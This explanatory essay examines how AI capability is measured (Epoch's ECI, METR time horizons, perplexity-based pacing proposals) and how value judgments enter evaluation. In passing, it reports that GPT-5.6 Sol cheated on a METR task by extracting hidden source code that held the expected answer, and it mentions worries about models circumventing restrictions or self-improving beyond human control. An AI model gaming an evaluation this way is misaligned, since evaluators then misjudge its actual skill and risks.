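| Logarithm of the odds of a right answer | Up 1.39 | Up 1.56 | Speeding up slightly |

Each model beats the one before it in every row, but the rows disagree about whether progress is speeding up.

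Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay from August, argues that no measure of general AI capability supports claims about distance or ratio. In outline, the argument is this:

1. A test result is evidence of some narrower quality, such as how often a model answers questions like these correctly.
2. That quality is related to capability, but nobody knows the shape of the relation.
3. A loose relation is enough to preserve the order of models most of the time. It preserves distances only if it is almost exact.
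4. No existing measure of AI has a relation that exact.

Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but calling them 50 per cent better would be absurd. Running speeds can be compared this way because speed is little more than distance divided by time, so a person who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Most abilities are more like football than sprinting. Lewis points out that Zinedine Zidane didn't run ten times faster than other professionals or kick the ball ten times harder, yet the best players' earnings and trophies are many times those of the rest.

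Ratings from head-to-head contests come closest to an exception. Chess ratings can be converted to a scale on which doubling a player's number doubles their odds of beating any opponent. This works because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at it. But a model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 coding contests isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding, since it may have won only narrowly each time.

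Lewis also observes that the importance of a gain depends on the use. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a per cent may be all that matters. For a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs, even a low success rate could be transformative, and later gains would add less. Choosing a row of the table for this kind of reason is a value judgment about which gains are worth most. A statistician who thinks the logarithm of the odds tracks an underlying ability is making a modelling assumption, which evidence could count against.

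### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from about 50 benchmarks into one number for each of about 200 models, although most models have taken only a minority of the tests. It rests on this formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α (alpha) is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
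- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent.

With a discrimination of 1, the curve gives these scores:

| Capability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

Epoch AI's software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the published scores. Like factor analysis, it summarises many tests with one dimension. On the index, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent on this benchmark is as large as a rise from 73 to 88 purely because of the shape of the curve.

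The index's zero and unit are conventions, so the ratio of two scores means nothing. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version and scores 150 on the current one. The shape of the curve is a modelling assumption. In the paper that introduced the index, a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve. With the straight line, a rise from 50 to 80 per cent is twice as large as a rise from 80 to 95, but with the logistic curve it is slightly smaller.

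More data could help to choose between curves. For example, chess statisticians switched to the logistic curve because weak players beat strong ones more often than the older curve predicted. Lewis concedes that another reasonable curve would leave the broad picture much the same. The assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, only shifted or stretched, is more doubtful. Without that assumption, the scores rank the models but don't measure how far apart they are.

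The mix of benchmarks in an index can also change how models rank. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 on the full index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, while Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. Astra's overall lead therefore depends on how much of the index consists of software benchmarks. How large that share should be in a measure of general capability is a value judgment.

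People's impressions can also conflict with the index. In the original paper, the estimated step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many users had been less impressed by the later step. The suggested explanations were that people had got used to the many releases in between, or that there were too few data on older models. Lewis thinks the sizes of both steps come mostly from the assumptions used to estimate them. Users' impressions are no better a measure, since surprise depends on what people expected.

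### METR's time horizon

METR expresses progress in hours, which have a true zero and a fixed unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which in most cases works like this:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that gives the agent's chance of success for every length of task.
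4. The *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it is four in five.

The horizon measures difficulty. If an agent with a two-hour horizon finishes a two-hour task, it usually does so several times faster than a person would.

The choice of 50 or 80 per cent can reverse a ranking. Suppose model X's odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long, while model Y's odds fall to a quarter:

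| | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| Model Y | 12 hours | 6 hours |

A programmer who can spot a failed attempt in a minute might reasonably accept a lower success threshold than someone who would have to spend a day looking for the mistake. The choice of threshold is a value judgment about how much failure matters. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon for practical reasons. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

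The threshold also affects how much one model appears to improve on another. The 50 per cent horizon rose by 145 per cent, from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. According to Lewis, the 80 per cent horizon rose by only about 40 per cent.

These figures are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because the task set had too few long tasks. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest results, using a set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working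 week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Benchmark designers also have to choose whose completion times define a task's length. METR uses professionals who are new to each project. On some maintenance tasks from METR's own code, its staff were about ten times as fast as these professionals. If METR used staff times instead, a five-hour task of this kind would count as a half-hour task, and a model that could just manage it would have a time horizon one-tenth as long.

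Claims about progress also depend on grading. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting this as a failure is right if the score is meant to show skill at the assigned work, but in a test of hacking, the same behaviour might be the skill of interest.

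### Whether hours measure capability

The 50 per cent horizon rose by 426 minutes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, from 293 to 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have added more capability than the whole earlier history of AI, which Lewis considers absurd. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step, the update was about 1.3 steps, which is large but not absurd.

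Lewis suggests that the exponential growth may come from how long people take over hard tasks. Someone who knows the multiplication tables answers a multiplication question in a second, while a person without much mathematics might need weeks of study to answer one question from a doctoral exam. These times differ by a factor of about a million, but few people would say the abilities differ that much. If human working time rises exponentially with difficulty, a steadily improving model's horizon will grow exponentially. METR's results fit this description, since a model's horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 per cent of the tasks it completes.

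The best reply is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so doubling the length of tasks an AI can do is a meaningful ratio whether or not anyone calls it intelligence. Lewis grants much of this but doubts that the horizon closely predicts economic value. While the horizon rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies found that AI's effect on programmers ranged from making them 20 per cent slower to making them 20 per cent faster.

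*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) offers a different kind of support. The analysis allowed for errors in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. Large systematic errors could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the time between doublings. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon figure. The check doesn't address Lewis's objection, which is about whether a doubling of the horizon is a fixed amount of capability.

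METR says that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, partly because the tasks METR tests have clearer goals than most real work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change in the pace of progress on four measures: the ECI, METR's 50 per cent horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted the later ones.

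The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. WeirdML showed no acceleration. Another Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the change in the ECI to April 2024, when its growth rate rose by 90 per cent, and the change in METR's horizon to October 2024, when growth rose by 40 per cent.

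Epoch AI found that the time horizon accelerated, meaning that it began doubling faster. The analysis used the logarithm of the horizon, on which steady doubling is a straight line. In plain hours, steady doubling already counts as acceleration, because going from 8 hours to 16 adds more than going from 1 to 2. Using the logarithm is a modelling choice, and a reader who didn't know about it could misunderstand the result.

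Lewis thinks a change in the tests might explain part of the speed-up. Suppose a model's chance of getting one small action right rises from 98 to 99 per cent. Its score rises by one percentage point on a test of single actions, but from 36 to 61 per cent on a test of tasks that each take 50 such actions in a row. METR's set combines short, single-action tasks with longer tasks that take many actions, and the trend steepened at about the point where models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. Many new reasoning benchmarks also entered the ECI from 2024, and these separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones.

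Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Benchmarks may look sharper only because researchers have tried them on more models of the right level. WeirdML doesn't settle the matter either. It is a single benchmark, so a change in the mix of tests couldn't have produced a false acceleration there. But it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suspects that developers hadn't trained their models for such conditions. Its scores could therefore follow a straight line whether the acceleration elsewhere was false or was real but didn't extend to those conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

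This disagreement hardly involves values, since better data could show whether the ECI and the horizon sped up because of the models or the tests. Generalizing from these measures to AI as a whole does involve values. All three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers have worked hardest and a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without easy checks.

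METR's November results include some of those tasks. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These ratings show improvement, but nobody can calculate a growth rate from them.

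Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told reporters he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. In an essay earlier that month, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a single rate of AI progress is an average of very different rates, and it depends on how much weight each kind of task gets. Saying that the gap is growing also requires measuring performance on both kinds of task in comparable units. A safer claim is that models have passed most people at many checkable tasks but not yet at some open-ended ones.

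### What holds under any weighting

If a newer model scores at least as well as an older one on every task in a set and better on at least one, it ranks higher under any choice of positive weights. The difference between their weighted totals is the sum of each task's weight times the newer model's gain on that task, and no term in that sum is negative and at least one is positive. The ranking also stays the same under any rescaling of the scores that keeps their order, so it requires neither agreement about values nor an interval scale.

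GPT-5 passed this test against GPT-4 on the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues scored. Models that are closer together often fail it. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on most benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis placed it slightly lower on office work. Astra and Fable 5.1 each lead in one field, so neither is simply more capable.

Chance makes the test harder to pass. If two models are equally good at ten tasks, the newer one has only about one chance in a thousand of coming out ahead on all ten. An evaluator should therefore look for clear losses and ignore tiny ones. A model can also improve on every task in the set while getting worse at something nobody tested.

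An order is enough for several other useful claims:

- *Time behind the leader.* If one company reaches in June a level that another reached in January, it is five months behind, whatever the scale, because the calendar supplies the units.
- *Steps that contain other steps.* The distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra is greater than the distance from GPT-5 to Astra on any scale that puts the three models in that order.
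- *Passing a fixed standard.* None of the models that Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that top the ECI.

Completed work can be reported without a scale. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three International Mathematical Olympiad problems with proofs checked in the Lean proof assistant, and this is a fact under every definition of intelligence. A list of such achievements shows what is possible, but it doesn't measure the speed of progress, since ten small theorems may be worth less than one great one.

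Lewis likewise recommends replacing questions about general capability with specific ones where possible. Someone worried about cyberattacks can look at incidents and insurance premiums. For broad questions, Lewis considers economic figures the least bad summary, because people already know why a doubling of unemployment would matter.

Lewis leaves open the possibility of a real scale. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different distances between temperatures until physicists developed a theory of heat that they could use to work out which readings to correct. A similar theory of AI capability would replace modelling assumptions with knowledge, but people might still have to judge which capabilities matter most.

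### Rules that depend on the size of a step

Proposals to slow AI development have made these questions practical. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using *perplexity* as a shared measure for safety standards (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The *pretraining loss* is the logarithm of perplexity for a model that has only been trained to predict text. Under the proposal, companies would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

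Loss has exact units, so claims about how fast it falls are meaningful. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, about seven times as fast. This doesn't mean that the models' capability has been growing seven times as fast.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, the most important being that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists figures for several OpenAI models. The capability scores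 come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. That version uses mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the three but the middle score, so the two measures rank the models differently. This is a factual reason not to rely on loss alone, whatever one thinks is worth measuring.

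The other drawbacks come from how companies would respond to a limit. They could change a model's measured perplexity by changing how they train or test it, and they might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic also warns, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), that companies could use the time to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate how a company could manipulate the measure with the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so it could stay within the limit. They still think perplexity limits could be a useful part of a larger set of rules.

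In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants a legal speed limit to keep AI from improving itself without human control. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes wording under which a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve future models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. To apply this rule, someone would have to decide how large a gain is significant.

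Suppose the law set the threshold at five points on a capability index. A company could then train models that score 160, 163, 166 and 169, and none would have to wait because each is only three points above the one before, although the last is nine points above the first. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period would close this loophole, and the model at 166 would have to wait. But the rule would still work only if five points meant the same at 160 as at 120 and the benchmarks covered the abilities that make self-improvement risky.

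Lifland estimates that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, generously assuming that it applied to every small improvement. A high threshold would exempt many of these improvements and shorten the delay.

Anthropic's voluntary version does not depend on how large an advance is. For 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that 14 days is far too short. That dispute is about how much danger there is and how much of it to accept, and no capability scale could settle how much to accept. The rule does, however, require ranking models by capability. If a lead in any field counts as advancing the frontier, both Astra and Fable 5.1 would qualify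 when compared with each other. If only the overall score counts, which one qualifies depends on the mix of benchmarks.

A regulator could instead write rules about the specific activity that causes concern. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Computing power has standard units, but measuring the share of research done by AI requires someone to choose whether to count tasks, hours or the importance of the results, as with the share of paid work in the town of carers and programmers. An AI system that writes 90 per cent of the code but chooses none of the experiments could be doing most of the research or very little of it, depending on what is counted.

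## Whether capability measurement can be free of values

A regulator who has decided what to count still has to decide how sure to be before acting on the result. No test of an AI system gives certainty, so the regulator always risks accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Philosophers of science call this *inductive risk*, and many of them think it makes value judgments part of weighing evidence, not only of choosing what to study.

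### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic statement of the argument ("qua" means "as"). Earlier critics of value-free science had often pointed to the choice of what to study, which comes before the research begins. Rudner looked for a value judgment within the research itself:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses.
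2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Scientists make value judgments as part of their work. For example, people want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

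An evaluator who tests an AI model for a dangerous capability can make two mistakes. A *false alarm* treats a harmless model as dangerous, and a *miss* treats a dangerous model as harmless. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, treating the model as harmless has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and treating it as dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. It is therefore better to treat the model as dangerous when

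*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

| How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm | Treat the model as dangerous if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| A third as bad | 75% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

Facts help determine how many hospitals a cyberattack could shut down and how much revenue a company would lose by delaying a release. But weighing patients' lives against that revenue requires a value judgment.

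Researchers often avoid the question by using a customary standard, such as accepting a 5 per cent risk of finding an effect that isn't there. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels. The standard also limits only false alarms, not the risk of missing a real effect. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts at an attack, and an evaluator runs 50 attempts. The evaluator has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no successes, although a criminal who could try 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed.

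### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first premise. He thought scientists should state how probable hypotheses are, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want to give it to children and a vet to monkeys, and the doctor needs to be surer that it is safe. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict may be wrong for one of them, whereas both can use a probability.

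The same is true of AI. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can do a week's work without supervision, and evaluators put the chance that a model can do this at 8 per cent. Monitoring costs little, so the developer may think that failing to monitor a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as monitoring a safe one. It should then monitor any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, including this one. Delaying the release for six months costs far more. If releasing a dangerous model on schedule is only 9 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the threshold for delay is 10 per cent and the release can go ahead. A single verdict on whether the model "has reached the dangerous level" would be a poor guide to one of these decisions.

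Rudner had answered this proposal in advance. A scientist who reports a probability of 8 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 8 per cent, which still requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory for assigning the probabilities. He also conceded that his view doesn't resemble science as people know it, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

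Rudner's answer seems weaker than his original argument. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain expresses uncertainty and needn't hold a further belief about the number. Mistaking 8 per cent for 9 also usually does less harm than mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one. But evaluators are rarely that precise. If they think the chance is between 3 and 15 per cent, the figure they choose to publish can determine whether the developer delays the release. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by distinguishing private decisions from public ones.

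### Judgments made before there is a probability

Heather Douglas gives a better reply to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists take inductive risks long before they have a result to report, and the people who use the result never hear about most of those risks.

Her main example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They fed rats different doses for two years and examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three examinations produced different tumour counts. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify some growths, so they took a majority vote.

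Maine relaxed its dioxin limits after the 1990 examination. A pathologist who classifies every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer and can lead to rules that are too weak. Classifying them all as cancer will raise false alarms, which can lead to needlessly expensive rules. An official who receives only the final count can't tell how the pathologists classified the borderline growths, so can't correct for it.

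Pathologists can often reduce this problem by working without knowing which animals received the chemical, so any bias affects both groups alike. That wasn't fully possible here because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed other signs of poisoning.

AI evaluators face borderline cases too. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had to decide whether to count cheating as failure, which gives a lower time horizon. If people are worried about models that get around restrictions, counting cheating as failure also makes evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous capability. Similarly, an evaluator who gives a model a harness with poor tools may find that it lacks an ability it would have if a criminal gave it better ones.

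Douglas doesn't think values can replace evidence. Hoping that a model is harmless is no reason to believe that it is. In her view, values should affect only how much evidence to require and which kind of error to avoid in doubtful cases. She also accepts that a better experiment can reduce both kinds of error at once, though cost limits this. For example, a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

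A defender of Jeffrey can suggest leaving the doubtful cases open. The pathologists could have reported both a low and a high count, and METR can calculate the time horizon twice, counting cheating first as success and then as failure. This works well for one or two choices. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) replies to a critic who wants to keep values out of risk assessment. It argues that research always involves some trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

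### Letting readers supply the values

Stating a result conditionally, as in "given these weights, A leads", leaves the weights to the reader. In the example near the start, System A was better at programming and System B at algebra and geometry. Instead of naming a winner, an evaluator could report this:

- A leads for anyone who gives programming at least 46 per cent of the weight, however they divide the rest.
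- B leads for anyone who gives programming less than 25 per cent.
- Between those figures, the order depends on how much of the rest goes to algebra.

People with quite different priorities can agree on all three statements, so many readers don't need to settle on exact weights. Checking how a result changes with the assumptions behind it is called *sensitivity analysis*. Summarizing the analysis as a single number, such as the finding that A leads under 41 per cent of all possible weightings, means treating every weighting as equally reasonable, including one that gives geometry 98 per cent.

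The method becomes unmanageable when there are many choices. Twenty yes-or-no decisions about tasks, grading and tools have more than a million combinations. Most of these decisions probably make little difference, so an analyst can vary only the few that seem important, but choosing them takes judgment, and an analyst can't vary a choice they haven't noticed. Reweighting also can't make up for missing questions, such as those on Kenyan law, which MMLU doesn't include.

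Readers also need expertise to use the conditions. *Unsocial Intelligence* cites research by Elabbar on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Developing emission figures takes advanced knowledge of carbon accounting, so a citizen who learns that the figures rest on a disputed value judgment usually can't work out what they would have been under a different one. A hospital manager would have the same difficulty with a footnote about the shape of the curve in a capability index. Conditional reporting therefore works best when only a few declared choices matter and readers can change them with simple arithmetic or an online calculator.

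### Rules for using values well

Some philosophers accept that values will influence research and try to distinguish good influence from bad. In *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, Anderson (2004) proposes that values may guide an inquiry but must not drive it to a predetermined conclusion. Anderson requires a study to "leave open a fair possibility that evidence will disconfirm" the hypothesis (quoted in Alexandrova).

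Anderson thinks the real danger is dogmatism, which people can avoid without giving up their values. Someone who believes that women should be free from violence isn't tempted to conclude that they already are. If anything, the belief makes violence easier to notice. People can also learn from experience that their values were mistaken, as many committed Communists in Eastern Europe did. If she is right, disputes about the weights in a benchmark needn't end in deadlock. A hospital that cared most about speed might give accuracy more weight after seeing a fast model's mistakes harm patients.

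Anderson's rule would exclude some bad benchmarks. Makers break the rule if they keep only the questions that model X got wrong and then present X's score of zero as evidence of how little X knows, because no other score was possible. The rule is less help in choosing between two honest tests. A model can do well or badly on both GDPval and GDPx, so both satisfy the rule, although they rest on different ideas of which work is valuable.

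Alexandrova's rules deal more directly with that choice. Her advice to researchers is to:

1. uncover the value judgments that their methods and measures presuppose
2. check whether these hold up when people disagree about values
3. consult the relevant parties.

The makers of a test for medical chatbots might find that their scoring penalizes a needless hospital trip as much as a missed heart attack. Few patients or doctors would accept that, whatever else they disagreed about, so the makers should change it. But patients and insurers might disagree about how many needless trips are acceptable, and the makers would then have to consult them.

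Alexandrova also describes a limited kind of value-freedom that even value-laden research can achieve. Once researchers have settled the value questions about measures, methods and how much evidence to require, moral and political values should no longer affect whether they accept a claim. AI evaluators can come close to this by publishing their grading rules and thresholds before a test. But the rules won't cover every surprise, such as a model finding source code that the evaluators thought was out of reach.

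Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rigor in AI* that careful AI research should include disclosing values. Under the heading "normative rigor", they ask researchers to state which norms and values influenced their work and whether these were appropriate. Such a statement takes little effort, but it can't include judgments the researchers never noticed, and a company can disclose a self-serving choice without changing it.

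### More measures and more people

Another remedy is to publish several scores without a total, much as HELM does. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li note that HELM's makers still see a place for single numbers, because they simplify decisions. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release will still need to combine the scores, and may do it less carefully than the benchmark's makers would have.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term "AGI" gives a false impression of agreement. They also think the appeal to generality lets researchers postpone deciding which abilities are worth building. They call this "generality debt" because the work is harder later. They recommend that the field set specific goals, pursue many goals and approaches instead of one, and give a larger role to other disciplines and to the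 people AI affects. For example, laboratories could divide their computing power more evenly among different lines of research.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that careful definitions of AGI, such as Google DeepMind's levels, can avoid some of the problems, and that they can't rule out a definition that avoids them all. They still reject AGI as the main goal, because people usually adopt it to unite the field behind one vision, and because the word encourages hype however carefully researchers define it. The claim about hype is plausible but empirical, and they don't test it. Their case for specific goals is stronger. A government that wants to prevent cyberattacks learns more from knowing which networks a model can break into than from knowing whether the model is AGI.

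*Unsocial Intelligence* focuses on who makes these choices. It observes that most definitions of AGI come from people with power over the technology, and few from those it is more likely to harm. It suggests the public could take part through, for example, elected representatives or citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people discusses an issue. It doesn't propose a referendum on every technical question.

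It is unclear who should belong to such an assembly. A cyberattack with an AI model could hit a hospital in a country where the developer has no customers, and AGI is supposed to affect nearly everyone. The members would also need a way to combine their views. Suppose three groups consider a miss 4, 9 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so their thresholds for delaying a release are 20, 10 and 1 per cent. Averaging the thresholds gives about 10 per cent. Averaging the ratios gives about 37, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.6 per cent. If the probability of danger is 8 per cent, the release goes ahead under the first method but is delayed under the second. Consulting people replaces the evaluator's values with theirs, but someone still has to choose how to combine them.

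Using many measures also makes comparison harder. If every hospital writes its own test, each may get a better answer to its own question, but nobody can tell whether a model that did well on one hospital's test would beat a model that did well on another's. Hospitals could reduce this problem by sharing a common set of questions and adding local ones.

A wide choice of measures also helps companies advertise their models. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe a practice called "rigging", which researchers have an incentive to engage in when they haven't agreed on how to evaluate a type of model: they pick tests that favour their own. Suppose five equally good models take ten unrelated tests, and chance alone decides which comes first on each. Each model then has an 89 per cent chance of coming first on at least one test, and its developer can advertise that result. Requiring every developer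 to publish results on a fixed list of tests would prevent this, but people with different values would first have to agree on the list.
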